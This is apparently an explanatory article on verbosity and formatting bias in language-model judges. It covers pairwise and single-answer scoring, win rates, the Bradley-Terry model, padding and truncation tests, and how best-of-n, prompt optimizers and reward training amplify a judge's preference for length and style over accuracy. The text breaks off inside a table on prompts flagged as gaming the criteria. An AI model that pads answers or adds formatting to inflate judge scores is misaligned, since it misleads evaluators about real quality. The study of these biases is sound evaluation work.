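# Verbosity bias in language-model judges and length-controlled scoring under optimization

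## How a judge's score becomes the target of a search

Verbosity bias is a language model's tendency to score longer answers higher than their content warrants. Language models now do much of the grading in their own field. Developers use one model, the judge, to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, tune prompts and supply the reward in training. These processes produce more of whatever the judge overrates, and length is about the easiest thing for them to add. Researchers have responded with corrections that subtract the effect of length or hold it constant. How well those corrections work depends partly on the statistics and partly on what happens when optimization continues against the corrected score.

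### What a judge receives and returns

A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of a blog post's quality, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested strong language models as a substitute for human graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other.

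In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and a set of instructions. It returns a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. In their prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The criteria of depth and detail already favour longer answers, although the prompt also includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. Judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

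In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, typically from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for this format has the same criteria as their pairwise prompt but no warning about length. Single-answer scoring requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But the scale has no fixed meaning. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, scored ten recent models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and found that scores differed by about two points depending on the judge. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves almost no room to tell good models apart.

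Human graders have similar trouble with absolute verdicts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million human votes on pairs of chatbots that never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is a decent argument for asking which answer is better instead of how good each one is. Pairwise comparison doesn't address length bias, though, because the judge still sees a long answer next to a short one.

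### From verdicts to a win rate

To turn verdicts into a measure of a model, an evaluator fixes a list of instructions and a baseline model, collects an answer to every instruction from both models, and asks the judge about each pair. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the win rate. Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict, in which case the evaluator averages the probabilities:

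$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the baseline, $N$ the number of instructions and $p_i$ the judge's probability of preferring $m$'s answer to instruction $i$. With four instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the win rate is 60%. Swapping $m$ and $b$ would change the 60% to 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

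Judges compare every model with a single baseline to save money. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Judging every pair took 173,250 comparisons per judge, against 16,500 with one baseline. But a win rate against one baseline is relative to that baseline's particular answers and their length. When they used OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, as the baseline, it beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those comparisons gave no information about how the others rank.

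AlpacaEval is the best-known benchmark of this type, and most work on length correction starts from it. It has 805 instructions, and in its current version GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed baseline and the judge. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), it began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length or style, because the human graders in their data had preferences similar to the judge's.

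Chatbot Arena uses people instead of a language-model judge. A visitor to the website types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that point count towards the ranking. The project began at UC Berkeley in 2023, was later known as LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. By Arena's count, users have cast more than 82 million votes. Researchers often treat its ranking as the standard that a cheap automatic benchmark should reproduce. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard", since internet users may also reward surface features over facts that are hard to check.

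### The logistic function and the Bradley-Terry model

Arena's visitors do not compare every model with one baseline, so an average of wins would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The Bradley-Terry model gets around this by giving each model a single number, its strength, and predicting every contest from the difference between two strengths. In the form that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use, the probability that model $m$ beats model $m'$ is

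$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}$$

where $\xi_m$ and $\xi_{m'}$ are the two strengths. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. It converts any number, however large or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives exactly one half, and reversing the sign turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$.

Suppose model A beats model B in 73 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 62 of 100. The strengths that fit these votes best are about 1.0 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. (Only differences matter, so one model's strength can be set to 0.) No votes compare A and C directly, but their strengths differ by 1.5, and the logistic function of 1.5 is 0.82, so the predicted chance that A beats C is 82%. With many models and millions of votes, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

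The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a bias matters most when two models are close in strength. Suppose that a longer answer brings a bonus of 0.2 on the strength scale. If the models are equally strong, the bonus raises the probability of winning from 50% to 55%. If the model with the longer answer is already 3 points stronger, the bonus raises it only from 95.3% to 96.1%. A statistician can correct for the bias by adding a term to the formula for the difference in length, or in formatting, alongside the difference in strength.

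### Four kinds of search

A score becomes a target as soon as some procedure proposes text, has the judge score it, and uses the result to decide what to keep. The skeleton is the same in every case:

```
start with a model, a prompt and perhaps a draft
repeat:
    1. propose   new answers, prompts or model weights
    2. generate  the answers that follow from them
    3. score     the answers with the judge    <-- the score enters here
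    4. select    keep, rewrite or reinforce according to the score
```

Best-of-n runs this loop once. The model writes n answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Neither the prompt nor the model changes. Developers have entered such systems in public rankings. On AlpacaEval's leaderboard of March 2024, as Dubois and colleagues reproduce it, Samba-CoE-v0.2 had a win rate of 21.8%, and its best-of-16 version had 27.0%.

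A prompt optimizer searches over instructions to a model. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes one that relies on a judge. The program keeps a pool of prompts, draws two of them and has a model produce output from each. A judge, which sees the outputs but not the prompts, decides which output better meets a written list of criteria and explains why. A second language model uses that feedback to rewrite the losing prompt and adds the new version to the pool. After 15 rounds, the program selects a winner. OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA, three widely used optimizers, normally work from labelled examples with known answers, so a longer output doesn't score higher because of its length. Verbosity bias becomes a problem when a judge replaces the labels.

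Iterative rewriting applies the loop to a single answer. The judge scores a draft and usually critiques it, the model revises the draft, and the revision replaces the draft if it scores higher. Each round starts from the higher-scoring version, so small changes accumulate, which cannot happen in best-of-n.

Training on a reward has the most lasting effect because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model that can score any answer. The training objective is usually the Bradley-Terry formula again, with reward in place of strength. The chatbot then writes many answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. In a common variant, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. In both cases, the habits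 that the reward favoured stay in the weights and appear in later conversations that no judge scores.

A public leaderboard works like a slow version of the same loop, with developers proposing the candidates. They try several variants of a model, check each one's rank, and build on the highest-ranked.

### What counts as verbosity bias

Zheng and colleagues defined verbosity bias as a judge's favouring longer answers even when these are less clear, accurate or good than shorter ones. Longer answers often are better, however. They can cover a case that the short answer missed, or show the steps of a calculation. A judge that prefers them for that reason is doing its job. The bias is only what remains:

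$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{the longer answer wins on content alone})$$

If a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and the answer's content justifies that choice in 60% of pairs, the verbosity bias is the 10-point difference. Format bias is the same difference calculated for headers, lists, bold text and other formatting.

The second term is the hard one because nobody observes it directly, so experimenters build pairs of answers for which they know it. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a rephrased copy of the list in front of the original. The result is about twice as long but adds no information, so a judge has no good reason to prefer it. If experimenters instead cut an answer short, the longer version is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that all the judges tested chose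 the complete answer in 88% to 100% of those pairs. On padded pairs, some judges favored the longer answer and others the shorter one. A raw correlation between length and score would mix the two kinds of pairs.

For ordinary answers, which no one has padded or cut on purpose, separating the effect of quality from the effect of length requires a statistical model or human judgment. Human votes are an imperfect standard because people also like long answers, sometimes for poor reasons, so a judge can agree closely with human voters and share their bias. Dubois and colleagues distinguish two causal effects of an answer's quality on the verdict, a direct one and an indirect one that runs through the answer's length. Their correction tries to remove the indirect effect, and whether it removes too much or too little depends on how much of the added length was useful.

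### Why a small bias grows under search

Verbosity bias can be nearly negligible in a one-off evaluation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 recent judges tested on MT-Bench, but warns against generalizing beyond that setting. A slight preference for length barely changes the ranking if the models being compared write answers of similar length and nobody chose those lengths to suit the judge.

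Random error in judging is larger but fairly harmless for rankings. Ayyagari ran the same Gemini judge ten times on identical AlpacaEval items and measured a flip rate of 5.3% for individual verdicts, yet no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed. Random errors cancel because they go in both directions, whereas a bias always goes in the same direction, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it and repeated selection accumulates it.

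A toy calculation shows how quickly a search can come to favour length. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus one fifth of length. Among the candidates, quality and length vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Length then explains less than 4% of the variation in scores, so a study of single answers could easily miss its effect. Yet the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations longer than the mean. Suppose the search then uses up the easy improvements, leaving candidates that differ only a fifth as much in quality as before. With the same judge, the highest-scoring of 16 is now, on average, 1.25 standard deviations longer than the mean. If the next round starts from that answer, the selected answers tend to get longer again.

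The assumption that length keeps varying after quality stops improving is realistic, because length is easy to change. Making an answer more accurate may require a better model, but making it longer takes only a sentence in the prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told AlpacaEval's baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its usual answers, without length correction, rose from 50.0% to 64.3%.

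Search also makes length a less reliable sign of quality. When people or models write answers without regard to the judge, length can be a fair sign of effort and completeness, and a judge that favors longer answers will often be right. Once developers select for length, many long answers are long only because length raises the score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value when people make it a target. AlpacaEval's designers, for example, had accepted the judge's preference for length as roughly human, which was defensible while the benchmark was a development tool. After it became a public leaderboard, as Dubois and colleagues recount, model builders could exploit the preference to a degree that human graders would probably not have allowed.

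## How strongly judges favour longer and more formatted answers

A search amplifies whatever preference the judge already has, so the initial strength of that preference matters. It looks very strong in raw figures. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared four models' summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. *AudioJudge* (2025) similarly reports that every audio model tested as a judge favoured the longer of two spoken answers with equal ratings.

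A longer summary may cover more of the article, so the 74% does not measure bias. To isolate the bias, experimenters can pad an answer, truncate a complete one, or compare the judge's choices between unaltered answers with people's choices. Padding is the most informative method. Truncation cannot distinguish a careful reader from a judge that just likes length, because both choose the complete answer. But padding is artificial, and people's choices reflect their own taste for long answers.

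### Early tests: repeated lists and human choices

In the repeated-list test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023, judges compared 23 answers with versions padded by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only two. One question asked about the central dogma of molecular biology and the processes involved. The original answer listed transcription and translation, and the padded one listed each of them twice. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more comprehensive, while GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the short one. All three judges could compare texts well enough to declare a tie when the two answers were identical, but they made mistakes when the repetition was reworded.

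Zheng and colleagues probably used their standard pairwise prompt here. If so, its warning about length did very little to reduce the two weaker judges' bias toward longer answers.

GPT-4's good result on repeated lists is weak evidence about how it judges ordinary long-winded answers, because repeating a list is a crude way to lengthen an answer. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) studied answers that nobody had padded. They had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The relationship was smooth for two of the prompts and noisy for the third, which asked for a comparison of smartphones.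 This makes it harder to correct for length afterwards with a single formula.

Saito and colleagues point out that this experiment can't establish a bias, since Vicuna's longer answers may have been better. So they turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant. People in this dataset also tended to choose the longer conversation. When they had, GPT-4 usually agreed with them. When they had chosen the shorter one, GPT-4 often picked the longer one anyway. Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as the difference between the two error rates:

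$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

A positive value means that the judge favours length more than people do, and a negative value means that it favours brevity more. The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when people had chosen the shorter conversation than when they had chosen the longer one.

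I̶n̶ practice this measure probably overstates the bias.

Suppose a judge can't tell which of two conversations is more helpful. Because people in this dataset chose the longer one more often than not, the judge would agree with them most often by always guessing "longer". All of its wrong guesses would then fall on pairs where the person chose the shorter conversation, so its bias score would be high even though this was its best strategy. The measure also ignores the size of the length difference. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend plotting agreement against length difference alongside the score.

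### Differences between judge families

In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik ran both the padding and truncation tests on five judges from four companies. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions (64 words on average) and then an expanded version (178 words on average) that was supposed to add no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary.

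| Judge | Padding bias, plain prompt | Padding bias, step-by-step prompt | Padding bias, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

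With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. Claude chose the complete answer over the truncated one every time, so it does not simply prefer short answers. Soumik concludes that Claude and GPT-4o respond more to quality, and that verbosity bias varies by model family.

The sample is too small to support all of that. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a bias score can be as large as ±0.28. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is harder to attribute to chance. The materials are also flawed, because Gemini's "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was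 the original.

The step-by-step prompt requires the judge to write out an analysis before its verdict. The combined prompt also asks for scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and each comparison is run in both orders. Of the ten padding scores under these two prompts, eight are higher than with the plain prompt, one is unchanged and one is lower. GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for length. Yet the combined prompt also increased some judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. A developer who chose a judge prompt by its agreement with people could therefore end up with a judge that favours length more strongly. Criteria such as completeness and depth may partly explain the higher padding scores, but GPT-4o's score rose almost as much with the step-by-step prompt alone.

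Soumik ran these judges between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no verbosity bias in 21 recent judges, but it used MT-Bench, and it isn't clear whether the models have improved or the test was less sensitive. The 74% figure for summaries, from November 2026, suggests that judges still often choose longer texts, but it doesn't settle the question because it doesn't separate verbosity bias from the effect of content.

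### Is a preference for more information a bias?

Most long answers contain more information than short ones, and a judge may be responding to that. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build a model of the win rate on this idea. They assume that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two components:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

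Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues estimate with conditional entropy. Repeating the same text makes an answer longer but doesn't change its information mass.

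They tested desirability first, using AlpacaEval's instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline. They varied the prompt that produced the answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4's usual answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy, so this judge did not reward length alone. Answers prompted to be biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail did much worse than the usual ones, and answers prompted to be relevant or logical did better.

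Hu and colleagues then varied the amount of information in GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 won 16.0% of comparisons against its usual answers when prompted to be concise, and 65.8% when prompted for detail. They also had GPT-4 write answers within fixed ranges of length for AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares answers of similar length. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of comparisons against the usual answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although information mass was still rising.

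Hu and colleagues explain the drop as a loss of desirability, since very long answers can become less consistent. That is plausible, but they don't measure desirability separately, so their model of quality could be made to fit almost any result. The experiments show that length and information affect a judge differently, but not that quality is the sum of two parts.

A preference for information is a bias only if readers don't want the information. Hu and colleagues asked 25 technology workers who know language models to make the same comparisons as the judge, GPT-4. The workers preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, about four points less than GPT-4, and the concise answers 10.8% of the time, about five points less. They also preferred the concise answers less often than GPT-4 did when Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B wrote them. By this standard, the judge had no consistent bias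 towards length.

Saito and colleagues borrow their measure from research on fairness, where an attribute such as race or gender should have no effect on a decision. They argue that length is different because it should have some effect on how a judge evaluates an answer.

Entropy doesn't account for what the user needs. One AlpacaEval instruction asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with more than 500 words on context, tone and potential harm, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one. The extra material may have been true and on topic, but the question didn't call for it. A judge that generally prefers more information will choose well when the user requests a travel guide but badly when the user asks a yes-or-no question, and an average over 805 instructions doesn't show this difference.

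Some scorers favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which each model had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. A language model rewrote solutions at two to three times their length to produce verbose versions. Four of the five reward models were less accurate when the correct solution was the verbose one, and one 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Only the oldest type of model in the test, based on DeBERTa, favoured longer solutions, with an accuracy of 49.5% when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage, but this preference was strong only when it scored summaries one at a time.

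On ordinary chat answers, reward models favour detail much more uniformly. All ten that Hu and colleagues tested gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. They attribute this to the training data. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model trained on such data can learn that length itself is good.

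### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because an experimenter can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed one feature at a time from answers that contained it and asked judges to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature and counted a tie as half a win, so an indifferent judge would give the version with the feature a 50% win rate. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that win rate was 89.5% for bold text, 87.3% for links, 86.8% for emojis, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 75.8% for lists.

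I'd be cautious

 about reading the figures for links and lists as pure bias, since a link can be useful and a list can be easier to read. Bold text and emojis have less of an excuse. Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers that people and GPT-4 had chosen in existing datasets. Both tended to choose longer answers with more bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

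Reward models' preferences varied much more. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, preferred bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, preferred bold text less often than FsfairX did, at 77.5%, but preferred lists more often, at 84% compared with 68.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then showed how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, deleted every answer that contained the feature being tested, and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, almost exactly neutral. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. About 100 such pairs (0.14%) raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. The same share of pairs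 for bold text raised that preference from 57.5% to 88%.

The likely reason is that formatting is the only difference between the answers in each added pair, so every pair reinforces the same preference. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in dozens of ways, which gives the reward model only weak evidence about which difference mattered. But real preference data also contains far more than 500 pairs in which the better-formatted answer won.

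With the plain prompt, formatting had a larger effect than padding on all of Soumik's five judges except Llama. He presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, which adds headers, bullet points and bold text, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude strongly favoured markdown although it had not favoured padding. The step-by-step prompt, which had tended to increase the preference for length, reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

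Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers, one of them the author, are a weak baseline, but the choice of readers is unlikely to explain the 40-point difference between them and Gemini Pro. Preferences also varied by subject. Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown in every mathematics pair, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose.

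### Style against factual accuracy

A judge's preference for well-presented answers would do limited harm if it only broke ties. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can outweigh a factual error. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline. They made one type of change at a time to all the answers from their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

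| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The instructions for compressing the answers prohibited changing or removing any factual claim, yet compression lowered the score almost five times as much as putting a factual error in every answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because compression alters the whole text and the error alters one statement. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style. Either way, a developer who relies on the score would raise it much more by adding words than by fixing facts.

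Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, then compared those ratings with the overall verdict. Across the models they tested, and averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The style correlation is suspiciously high. It could mean that style determines the verdict, but a judge might also rate an answer's style highly because it already prefers that answer. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed.

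To check whether judges' preferences reflect real progress, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. All of its 152,380 items have known correct answers. They found that judges' preferences did not correlate with these measures. In a smaller comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Part of that gap is expected, since a chatbot can be pleasant to use without knowing more facts, but it does make a rising score from a judge weak evidence of greater accuracy.

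A 2026 benchmark applies the same question to research proposals, where good presentation can easily hide weak content. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding real content. A few combined weak substance with persuasive presentation. The resulting benchmark, SciStyleBench, has three main measures:

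- The style bias index is the average change in a judge's score, in either direction, when only the style changes. A neutral paraphrase serves as the point of comparison.
- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the idea with better substance a higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive language.

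Averaged over four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, the style bias index was 0.566, the substance recognition rate was 50.4% and the adversarial win rate was 55.4%. The last two figures are not directly comparable to a coin flip, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0% on both. One specialized reviewing model came close to that. It had a style bias index near zero in one setting and never scored the better idea higher, so a low index is useful only if the judge also distinguishes between ideas.

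Judges also varied widely around the average. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong plain idea above the weak persuasive one 94% of the time, compared with 63% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. A bigger or newer judge is not necessarily safer. The style bias index ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether wordier proposals scored higher or lower. Human checkers found that 92.5% of the wordier versions in their sample kept the original substance, so differences in substance may justify a small part of the change in scores.

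### Telling the judge to ignore style

Ji and colleagues tried a prompt that asked judges to consider the influence of style before scoring. It barely helped on average. The adversarial win rate rose from 55.4% to 57.1%, and the style bias index went up slightly. The effect on individual judges was large but unpredictable. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-27B's adversarial win rate rose from 63% to 85%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 75% to 53%.

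Asking judges to rate specific qualities may reduce length bias more than warning them against irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's preferences were less biased in UltraFeedback, where it had rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following separately. Preferred answers were 13% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval's data. But the two datasets contain different answers, so the instructions may not be the cause. Most of Soumik's judges favoured length more strongly with his combined prompt, which also asked for separate ratings.

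Ji and colleagues had more success when they gave the judge specific information about each proposal. A second model identified the style, estimated how far it departed from neutral writing, and listed what the judge should not reward. When an ordinary language model supplied this information, the adversarial win rate rose to 85.3%, but the style bias index nearly doubled to 0.999, apparently because the judges penalized elaborate presentation instead of ignoring it. Judges helped by a small model trained for the task avoided this problem and reached an adversarial win rate of 89.9% and a substance recognition rate of 75.9%. Their style bias index was 0.501, compared with 0.566 for judges without help, so their scores still depended on style almost as much.

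## How search makes prompts and outputs longer

Suppose a prompt optimizer tries eight versions of a prompt in each round. It keeps the version whose answer the judge scores highest. A second language model, the rewriter, then uses the judge's critique to write eight new versions.

Several parts of this loop can make prompts and answers longer. The rewriter may tend to add text regardless of what the judge prefers. The judge may score longer answers higher, so the program selects them more often. The critique may list what an answer lacks, and the rewriter then adds it. A developer whose prompts or answers keep growing needs to know which of these is responsible, because correcting the judge's score for length changes what the program selects but not the rewriter's tendency to add text.

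### How much length one round of selection adds

The growth that comes from selection alone is easy to estimate. Take a set of candidate answers to the same question. Let their lengths have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and let length correlate with the judge's score at $r$. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), expected length rises in a straight line with the score:

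$$E[L \mid z] = \mu + r\,s\,z$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the average score. The program keeps the candidate with the highest $z$. On average, the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is a known constant, $e_n$, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Putting $e_n$ in place of $z$ gives the expected growth in one round:

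$$\Delta L = r \cdot s \cdot e_n$$

With eight candidates, a correlation of 0.3 between length and score, and a standard deviation of 150 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), length grows by 0.3 × 150 × 1.42, or about 64 tokens, per round. At that correlation, length accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. If each round's candidates vary around the previous winner's length, ten rounds add about 640 tokens, or nearly 500 English words.

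Repeated rounds of selection add much more length than a single large round. Under the same assumptions, picking the best of 64 candidates once adds about 105 tokens, while splitting the same 64 judgments into eight rounds of eight adds about 510.

The formula doesn't separate bias from merit, since $r$ is positive even for a perfect judge if longer answers really are better. It also rests on assumptions that real searches violate to different degrees:

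- Joint normality. Real lengths usually have a long upper tail, and a judge's taste for length needn't follow a straight line.
- Inherited length. A rewriter that starts from the winning draft will probably keep most of its length. If each rewrite keeps only half of the extra length, growth levels off at about 128 tokens above the starting point.
- Constant spread. If longer drafts also vary more in length, growth compounds. Starting from 500 tokens with a spread of 30% of the current length, ten rounds lead to about 1,670 tokens, compared with 1,140 if the spread stays at 150.
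- Constant correlation. $r$ tends to rise once the search has used up the easy improvements in quality, and it may fall once answers get very long.

For some judges in *Judging the Judges*, $r$ may be close to zero or negative from the start. A search against a judge that prefers brevity should shorten answers.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest compared with those found in early reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets. WebGPT contains human-ranked answers to general questions, Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the better and the worse reply under different instructions. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

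Their data also allow a rough estimate of the growth. In the three settings, the longest of eight answers was 41, 46 and 58 tokens longer than the average answer. This gap is $s \cdot e_8$ in the formula, so multiplying it by $r$ gives the expected growth from choosing the answer with the highest reward, which is about 30, 25 and 39 tokens. The average RLCD answer had 59 tokens, so one round of best-of-eight would lengthen RLCD answers by about two thirds.

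### Growth of the prompt

Prompt optimization can lengthen the prompt, the output, or both. For example, adding a short request for as much detail as possible lengthens every answer, while the output can be a single line even when the prompt runs to several thousand characters.

The most detailed figures on prompt growth come from tests of PrefPO, the judge-based optimizer that Rahul Singhal and colleagues developed at Distyl AI. (Prasann Singhal, who led *A Long Way to Go*, is a different researcher.) They compared it with TextGrad, which revises a single prompt each round according to a language model's critique. Both optimizers ran for 15 rounds, with GPT-5 critiquing and rewriting the prompts and GPT-4o carrying them out. The test set, IFEval-Hard, has 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. GPT-4o had failed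 each prompt at least once in 20 attempts.

| Prompts | Length relative to the original | Flagged as gaming the criteria | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 12.8% | – |
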